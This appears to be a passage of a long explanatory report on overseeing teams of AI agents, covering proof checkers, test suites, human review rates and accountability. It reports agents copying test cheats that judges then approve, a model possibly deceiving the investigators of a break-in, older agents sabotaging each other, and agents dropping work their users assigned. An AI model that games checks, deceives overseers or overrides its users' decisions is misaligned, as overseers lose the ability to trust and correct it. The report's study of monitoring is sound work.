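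Agents can also be too trusting. In the test of unreliable informants, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing the reports, which overlapped, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. As that rate rose, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A lead agent reading its sub-agents' reports is in much the same position.

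The third failure is that a group can ignore a fact that only one member knows. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town, and only one other agent knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Two more facts, also split between agents, rule out West City. North Hill is the right choice, but the agents can only work this out by pooling what they know.

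In Anthropic's version, described earlier, most groups did far worse than a single agent with all the facts, and only those running Mythos 5 came close. The agents either never mentioned the decisive fact or didn't press it once the others had agreed.

Li, Naito and Shirado found a similar gap with 15 models from 2025 and earlier. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion. People have the same weakness, although it was milder in this study. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

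### An outside judge, or better teams?

These results could mean that a team of agents can't be trusted to police itself, so somebody outside it has to judge the work. They could instead reflect defects in particular models and badly designed teams, which developers will fix.

A lot of evidence supports the second reading. Opus 5.5 didn't copy cheats, Opus 4.5 removed most of the ethics gap on two of three kinds of task, and Mythos 5 handled both liars and hidden facts far better than other models. Simple team rules can also have large effects. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent first share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the favourite option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80%.

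An outside judge wouldn't have helped much there unless someone had first brought up the fire in the discussion. A judge who receives a unanimous recommendation of East Town, with sensible reasons, can't tell that one agent kept quiet about the fire.

Cheating is different, because the team already had a rule against it and most agents broke it. A judge is useful here if it is good and acts before the other agents see the work. Vaid's automatic check was a kind of outside judge, and much of the spread happened because it approved bad work. A judge that relies on the same check repeats its mistakes. Hu and colleagues used separate agents to accept or reject submissions. These agents blocked most cheats, but most of these judges let more cheats through when they knew the code had passed the tests. They also rejected some genuine solutions.

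A company that waits for better models also can't easily tell whether it has one. Results changed with the model version, the kind of cheat and whether agents could retry after a failure, and tests of a single agent revealed none of this. Anthropic itself argues that smarter or better aligned models don't automatically coordinate well. A company should probably test the whole team of agents on its own kind of work, and keep an independent check at least until it has done so.

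A person can't always do the independent check unaided. About 1,200 agents took part in the cheating that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). OpenAI invited three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but they didn't have time to read the records by hand. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the cheating, and couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

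Better coordination may not give people what they asked for, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. Agents running older models sabotaged each other for hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But in several of those runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages and the losers abandoned the work their users had assigned, a decision that belonged to the users.

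## Where can an automatic check replace a human reviewer?

An automatic check can replace a human reviewer when passing it establishes what the reviewer would want to know. AI agents that review other agents' work miss faults, share those agents' blind spots and sometimes copy their cheating. An automatic check avoids these problems because it compares the work with a fixed standard instead of relying on an agent's judgement, so it gives the same verdict whoever did the work.

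The table ranks four kinds of check from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The theorem, as written, holds in every case | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
| Comparison with a reference program | The new program matches the old one wherever the two were compared | Other inputs, and faults in the old program |
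| Test suite | The program gives the expected result on each test | Everything that nobody thought to test |
| Scoring rubric | A grader thinks the work meets a list of criteria | The grader's mistakes, and qualities not on the list |

Suppose the online shop has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each. There are 10 million ways to pair a customer with an invoice, and the code must block 9,990,000 of them. A test suite might try 50 of these. A proof that the code never shows a customer someone else's invoice would cover all of them, along with every customer who joins later.

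A reference program is a program that already does the job. It ranks above a test suite because it gives an answer for any input, so software can generate millions of inputs and compare the results. A test suite needs a person or an agent to work out the expected answers.

A scoring rubric hardly counts as an outside check, because a person or, often, a model still has to judge whether the work meets the criteria. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic used a model to score its 2025 research system's results on criteria such as factual accuracy and correct citations, but still needed people to find the errors that automatic grading missed.

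### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A Lean proof has to contain every step, including those an ordinary proof leaves for an expert to fill in. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on how the agents found the proof. They can guess, copy each other or misunderstand the mathematics. A weak sub-agent will waste time, but it won't get a false step accepted. This matters a great deal in large jobs. Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%.

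Lean has had bugs of its own. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two such kernels are therefore much closer to independent reviewers than two language models are.

Mathematicians already rely on Lean for proofs that nobody could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

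### What a person still has to read

A person has to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, matches what people meant. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that make the statement too easy to prove, because the kernel will accept the proof. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the agents would never prove it. But if someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be true because no such n exists, and the agents could prove it in one line.

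The person also has to read the definitions that the statement uses. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them completely. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in a few lines of Lean, but each entry on the list depends on a definition somewhere else. If someone defined one family on the list so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would become trivial.

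Finally, a proof can assume too much. Van Doorn's code included an axiom called "omitted", which lets Lean accept any statement without a proof. This was harmless because the code was only meant to state the theorem, but an agent that used the same axiom in a proof could get Lean to accept that 1 = 2. This cheat is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

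In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They followed a simplified published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so they didn't have to discover the proof themselves.

One researcher, Tianyi Peng, supervised the work. His mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions about priorities, such as getting a particular theorem "done soon". His organisational input probably mattered more. The first teams of agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped coordinating effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me maps which statements depend on which others, so agents can decide what to prove next.

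Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to know that the theorem was true. Anthropic checked that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community mathematics library. Kevin Buzzard, who started a separate effort at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, also reviewed the proof and agreed that it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

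Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal for this kind of check because its statement mentions only whole numbers. The agents had to define far more advanced objects to prove it, but an odd definition within the proof couldn't make the final theorem false. At worst, it would have made some intermediate results useless to anyone else.

### The same theorem in about 30 hours

Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Martin reports that they used a third as many output tokens and that their proof was a seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them.

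They did start with more help. Anthropic gave them the necessary definitions, 47 smaller results from the September proof, and 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones). This head start and the much larger team, as well as a better model, therefore contributed to the drop from 11 days to about 30 hours.

Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and let them organise the rest themselves. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how they organised the work. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five tables in the database for plans, assignments and finished work. It then assigned groups of 16 or 17 agents to the statements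 to be proved. After about 27 minutes the team had proved three, so the lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten.

The hardest milestone was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, some of them ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

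This freedom was acceptable because a grader checked every proof that an agent submitted to the shared main branch. A bad decision by the lead could waste hours of work, but it couldn't put a false theorem on that branch.

A proof checker doesn't show what the agents did to the computers they worked on, so Anthropic supervised their actions separately. The agents had no internet access. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action offline. These layers served the same purpose as approval prompts in ordinary coding tools. People wrote the statements, chose the tools and built the safeguards beforehand.

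### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a version in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof used to take days or even weeks. At a page a week, one person would need almost 300 years to formalise 15,000 pages.

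People had a larger part here than in either Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and say the team gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. The published proof also contained mistakes. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom Math counted 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to find a different proof.

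*ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that some of the published claims had counterexamples, so nobody could have formalised them as written. The researchers had to repair arguments and develop new ones, and specialists who knew the original proof took part. The kernel can reject an invalid step, but it can't determine what to prove instead.

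### Comparing a program with an original

Most software can't be checked by proving a theorem, but some can be checked against an existing program. Fans of old video games often have the finished program but not the source code its programmers wrote. They write new source code, compile it (turn it into machine code) and compare the result with the original. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game behaves exactly like the old one, so nobody has to test it by playing it.

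Checking whether rebuilt source code compiles to the original game's machine code suits agents well, because they can make thousands of attempts and learn at once whether each has worked. But the rebuilt game also has all of the original's bugs. A match also doesn't show that the new source code is readable, since variable names usually don't affect the machine code.

### What a test suite misses

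New software usually has no original to match, so companies rely on tests. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler that 16 Claude agents had written without continuous human involvement. Raymond (2026) reports in *AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功* that the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed about 99% of a demanding test suite.

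In Anthropic's account of the project, Carlini says most of his effort went into designing the agents' environment so that they could tell whether they were making progress. The agents worked to pass whatever tests they had, so incomplete tests sent them in the wrong direction. Even with good tests, the compiler had weaknesses that the tests didn't measure. It produced slow machine code, and its own source code was below expert standard. Carlini warned against trusting tests so much that people release software they don't understand.

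A program can pass every test and still fail on some real requests. If it fails on a share q of requests, the chance that it passes N random tests in a row is (1 − q)ᴺ, which is still 5% when q is about 3/N. So after 10,000 passes, a failure rate of 1 in 3,300 remains plausible. If customers of the online shop download 100,000 invoices a month, that rate would mean about 30 failures a month.

The calculation also holds only if the tests are correct and resemble real use. Many patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified failed stricter ones, and a whole team of agents can learn to cheat from a test that only a wrong answer can pass.

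### An operating system in eight days

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a much larger piece of software, a prototype operating system that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build from an empty folder. The model ran a team of more than 1,000 sub-agents, which worked day and night for eight days to write, test and review the code. The finished system starts up on a laptop, can save files, and lets users log in to a desktop with windows. It also includes drivers (programs that operate hardware) for the disk, keyboard and network.

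Booting is a fairly demanding check. The parts of an operating system depend on each other, and a fault in the disk driver alone can stop the whole machine, so if it boots, the essential parts must work, at least in ordinary use. The operating system was a much better result than the fantasy games from Anthropic's August experiments, which also had many interdependent parts. The newer model presumably helped, but the task may have helped too, since an agent can easily check whether a system boots and has no comparable way to check whether a game is fun.

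A successful boot is very weak evidence of security. Random tests estimate how often a program fails in normal use, but an attacker looks for the input that nobody tried. A login screen can accept every correct password and reject every ordinary wrong one, yet still let in somebody who types 10,000 characters. The network driver is even more exposed because it processes data from strangers. Neither Mediasat nor TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports a security audit of the system. The sub-agents reviewed the code, but agent reviewers miss many subtle faults.

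The eight-day run also can't show whether the system is maintainable, meaning that someone can change it later without breaking it. Late in the development of Carlini's compiler, new features kept breaking old ones until he added stricter tests for the existing features. A better test of the operating system would be to request a series of changes over several months and count what stops working.

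Work can be correct and still be hard for people to use. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports on OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it, and one said it needed serious rewriting. Engineers who inherit the agents' operating system could have the same trouble, although they could ask other agents to explain or maintain the code.

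The same launch included three electronic devices that Fable 5.2 had designed, such as a USB speakerphone. All three worked without electrical changes, but like the operating system, they were prototypes. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) notes that they hadn't gone through full electrical validation, heat testing or certification, and weren't designed for mass production.

### Reviewing the specification

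If an automatic check is strong enough, a person can review the specification, which states what the output must satisfy, instead of the output itself. This saves the most work when the specification is far shorter than the output. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it means reviewing one line instead of 13 million.

Specialists can still disagree about a specification after a proof passes an automatic check. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The physicists who examined the proof for OpenAI later released its Lean code and affirmed the result. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official description of the prize problem accepts the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved only if the proof also establishes further properties. This objection concerns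 the theorem's statement, so Lean can't settle it.

Formal proof also has uses outside mathematics. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta notes that engineers use it to confirm that chip designs work, and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Benefit rules suit the method because a law already sets out who should get what.

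The online shop could specify that customers may see only the invoices that belong to them. A person would then have to decide what "belong" means, including whether an accountant can see a client's invoices and what happens when two people share an account. Answering these questions is easier than finding a leak in several hundred lines of code, and the answers remain useful when agents rewrite the code. The shop would gain much less from specifying a good download page, because people mostly recognise one by looking at it. "Secure" is hard to specify for a whole operating system, since it covers every part that an attacker could reach.

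A person has to review the specification before the agents start, and the agents must not be able to change it afterwards. If the lead agent writes its misreading of "old invoices" into the specification, a proof will only confirm that the code always follows that misreading. Even a person who reads the specification first can miss the error, because a missing or mistaken rule is no easier to notice there than in code.

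## Do human reviewers catch what the agents miss?

Critics argue that most human review is a formality. A reviewer who approves nearly everything delays the work without making it safer, and may even make it less safe, because colleagues may take less care when they believe somebody else is checking. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, compares the phrase "human in the loop" to "sign this form" when nobody reads the form.

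In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents also makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the person in the loop, and they want developers to treat the limits of human attention as seriously as the abilities of the agents.

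### An hour of approvals

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 tool calls an hour, or 1,000 actions in total. If software sends 10% of them to a person and each takes two minutes to check, every hour of operation requires 200 minutes of review. Without breaks, that takes 3.3 people at a time, or ten people a day on eight-hour shifts. One person could keep up only if each check took 36 seconds or the software sent 3% of actions instead of 10%. At the original rates, 1,000 agents would need 67 reviewers at a time.

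The work would also be very dull. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the software picks the 10% at random, each reviewer would see a harmful action about once every 33 hours, after approving around 1,000 harmless ones. Nine out of ten harmful actions would never reach a reviewer.

A company can do better by sending people the riskiest actions, but it matters who chooses them. At the consultancy Cognizant, according to TechTarget, one agent can review another's work and decide that a human must step in. This saves a lot of time, but a person who sees only what an agent flags can't catch what the agents miss. If the flagging agent were as good as Opus 5.5 in the Django test, 45% of the faulty changes would go through without anyone seeing them. The person therefore also needs a random sample of the work that the agents passed. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already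 provide one.

### Bias, fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A related problem is anchoring, in which people who see an AI's decision before forming their own view become more likely to agree with it.

Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's reviews. The AI reviews redirected the developers' attention. They found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. This suggests that a person who starts from an agent's review may focus on what that review covers. The study doesn't show that the developers accepted anything wrong, so this isn't quite automation bias.

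Approval fatigue happens when people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a fifth of developers said they approve permission requests by default. That is consistent with approval fatigue, but the survey doesn't show that anyone's attention declined over time, and some of those developers may never have read the requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists the effect of AI-written pull requests on reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as a question for future research.

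The evidence on loss of skill is somewhat better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Reading and debugging code are the skills a reviewer needs most.

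Those developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to experts who already know the code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an observational study of colonoscopy at several centres, which raised the concern that doctors lose skill after working with AI, but an observational study can't rule out other causes.

Mitchell and colleagues add a more speculative worry. Developers often train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next model's faults would be harder for reviewers to see. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop and don't present a measured case of it.

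### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who should be good at review. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. They relied on four rules of thumb to review finished work.

| Rule of thumb | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan was good, the work is good | The agent may depart from the plan |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | All the faulty Django patches had passed their original tests |
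| A quick look will show any problem | A subtle fault looks like ordinary code |
| In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent | The person is least able to notice a mistake there |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed. Such agreement is some reassurance, but less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes.

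The developers mostly skipped the agent's reasoning and individual steps. One said the only thing that matters is what the agent did in the end.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because nobody can read everything several agents produce. Some shortcuts are much better than others. One developer argued that people could ignore the source code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured what the customer wanted. Reviewing a specification instead of the output is the same idea and has the same weakness, since someone has to notice what the tests or specification leave out.

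### How much agent-written code do people read?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts the recorded reviews of pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity). The table shows shares of all pull requests, calculated from those counts.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by a person, with or without AI |
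|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Written by agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Written by people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The first row shows a recorded human review on only about one agent-written pull request in six. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, human reviewers checked almost the same share of each. The low overall figure is therefore probably due more to the projects than to how people treat agents.

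The reviews differed in content. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review made up 66% of the total on agents' pull requests and 94% on people's, and even this class includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me). However, the data would not show when a person read a change carefully and merged it without commenting.

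Comment counts can also overstate how much people review agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people's pull requests took longer to merge, on average, than those of any of the five agents it studied, but pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments than people's did. The paper presents this as a sign that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work. But Duma and colleagues found that, in projects with pull requests from both people and agents, AI wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests, so a long discussion may involve very few people.

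In open-source projects run by AI developers, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. In the typical project, the review rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor. For accounts that submit the work of fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. They also quote staff at the leading companies, including Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

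### Do people catch different faults?

A human reviewer could miss many faults and still be useful if they catch some that the agents miss. This part of the case for human review has the best evidence.

Good measurements of how many bugs human reviewers catch are rare. The 50% catch rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark mostly reflects its design, although they report that their search of project histories found similar numbers of bugs caught before and after the merge. Even that ratio is unreliable, because they sampled and filtered the two groups differently. It probably also overstates the share of bugs that reviewers catch, since it leaves out bugs nobody has found yet.

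Opus 5 alone missed 28% of the bugs, and together with the human reviewers it missed 18%. The formula for two reviewers gives a correlation of about 0.17 between their misses, compared with 0.31 for Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of faults, but it suggests that a person is a more independent second reviewer than another model.

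Human reviewers did better than agents on bugs that make code harder to maintain, but worse on severe bugs and those that make software unreliable, which are the ones a company would most want them to catch. A person who reads the invoice code after an agent may be more likely to improve its structure than to find the leak.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and agents notice different bugs. The researchers collected the 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after the start of 2025, then had ten models search the code as it stood at the start of that period. The best run found only 20.8% of those bugs, but a panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with a human grader, considered about 85% of the agents' findings valid. So the agents were finding real bugs, but mostly not the ones people fixed.

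Errors in a single place, such as wrong arithmetic, made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle some kinds of input made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. At the online shop, an agent might notice that the code rounds tax incorrectly, while a person might notice that the download fails for customers with a foreign address.

Even within one type of bug, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna also overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. This supports keeping people involved, but not necessarily as reviewers. Maintainers had 18 months to learn of failures, including from users, an advantage that someone reading a pull request for ten minutes lacks.

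### When the person makes the result worse

Human reviewers who catch faults the agents miss may also overrule agents that were right, so their review doesn't guarantee a better decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

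The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If a company's agents are better than its staff at a task, giving a person the final decision could lower the average quality of the work.

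This result doesn't settle whether to keep a reviewer. The experiments measured performance on many kinds of task, including speed and creative quality, and a company may accept slightly worse average work if a person prevents one disaster. The loss of 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

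### Knowing what was wanted, and stopping the system

Defenders of human review also argue that a person knows what the customer wanted. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse on private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the project. Nobody measured whether the company's own developers would have found the bugs the agents missed.

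The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave examples of what agents fail to infer. One imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent would write code for exactly that trip, but the code should also let the user set the length of the stop. Only someone who understands the purpose of the work can supply such a missing requirement. The person who ordered the invoice feature knows that "old invoices" includes last month's, but a hired reviewer who approves 30 tool calls an hour probably doesn't.

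A person is also supposed to be able to stop the system. This works with a single coding agent, and one developer found that stopping it and starting again with a better prompt was more reliable than correcting it during the run. Stopping larger systems is less certain. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* (2026) describes a 2026 poll in which 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, in which time the 50 agents above could take another 1,000 actions. A company can test this by switching the agents off during a drill and timing how long it takes.

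### Making the review real

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support reviewers. Few have been tested in work with agents, so a company that adopts one should measure whether it helps.

Reviewers can make fewer, larger decisions if each agent finishes a whole unit of work before asking for a review. If each of the 50 agents completes one job an hour and a person spends ten minutes on each of the riskiest 10%, the reviews take 50 minutes of every hour, so one person can do them. That person also sees related changes together. However, nobody can stop a harmful command before it runs, so the agents need strict limits on what they can access or change. The meta-analysis gives some indirect support for using people selectively, since human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that this association may not be causal.

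Reviewers can record their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance. There are early signs that users dislike systems that do this, which may explain why vendors are slow to build them.

In the meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its output. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Evidence the reviewer can check is safer than an explanation. For example, if an agent claims that customers can see only their own invoices, the software could show the result of a test in which one customer requested another's invoice next to that claim.

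Leiva argues that a named person must be able to stop a process without a penalty, because otherwise nobody will stop it. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward high output, and would bar people from approving work they benefit from. Making reviewers accountable, a related idea, has experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

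Bodkin and colleagues want to use this effect in "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. An audit like this would catch the developer who approved code in a language they didn't know, but the audits are still a proposal.

**Seeded errors.** A company can plant known faults in the agents' work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of threats into X-ray pictures of baggage. This measures the reviewers' miss rate, which hardly any company seems to know. A reviewer who misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so catching all of about 60 planted faults is decent evidence of a miss rate below 5%. A poor reviewer will miss one much sooner. The planted faults must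 be as subtle as real ones, and the company must remove them all before customers use the product. Mitchell and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

### Security specialists who want to move on

Some of the strongest opposition to human approval comes from cybersecurity professionals. At the RSA security conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud argued that a human in the loop is too slow for many defences against attacks by agents. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports that a break-in can now take as little as thirty seconds. At that speed, a reviewer who needs two minutes would approve the response after the attacker was inside.

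Emma Smith, head of security at Vodafone, argued more broadly in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and prefer automated ones that they can prove over time. DeSouza has an interest in automation because he runs a business that sells security products, but Smith is a customer.

Others at the conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx thought most organisations weren't mature enough to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today, though he expected he might have to in future.

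Those who want to move away from human review of individual actions mostly propose giving people a different role. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* recommends that people audit the rules and limits that govern agents instead of individual transactions. In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI argues for narrowing agents' tasks and tools so that the system is safe even when an agent disobeys. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August still wanted human oversight of high-risk actions.

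The argument from speed is convincing for defence, where waiting can be worse than a mistaken response that somebody can later undo. It is much weaker for the online shop, which loses little if the new download button goes live a day later.

Randall Degges of Snyk, a software security company, told IT Brew that a company could decide when to remove the human reviewer by logging the AI's decisions, having a human judge whether they would have made the same ones, and removing the reviewer as agreement approaches 100%. This is better than guessing, but at 1,000 actions an hour, 99% agreement still leaves ten disputed actions, and one of them could be a command that deletes customer records. The reviewer also has to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce perfect agreement.

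## Who is answerable when a system of agents does harm?

Some companies keep a person in the loop mainly so that a customer or a court can hold somebody accountable for the result, a purpose that even a poor reviewer serves. Whether this justifies the delay from human review depends on whether accountability requires someone to approve the agents' work, or only someone to answer for it afterwards.

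### Causing harm, paying for it and explaining it

An agent can cause harm, in the sense that the harm wouldn't have happened without something it did. But it can't be liable, which means having a legal duty to make up for the harm, usually with money. It owns nothing, nobody can sue it, and it has no job or licence to lose. Switching it off is hardly a punishment, because the company can quickly start another copy.

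An agent can help explain its actions by logging them and giving reasons when asked. But the model writes those reasons afterward, and they may not describe what led to the action.

AI agents can't be liable because no law gives them the necessary legal status. The law does give that status to companies, which aren't human but can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have a legal status of their own, but the EU never created one. Such a status would do little for victims unless there were money to compensate them, and it could help the company that runs the agent avoid paying.

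*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, as saying that "the only accountable entity is the human being". This is right as a warning against blaming the software, but it is too narrow as a description of the law, because the party that pays damages is often a company.

### The PocketOS deletion

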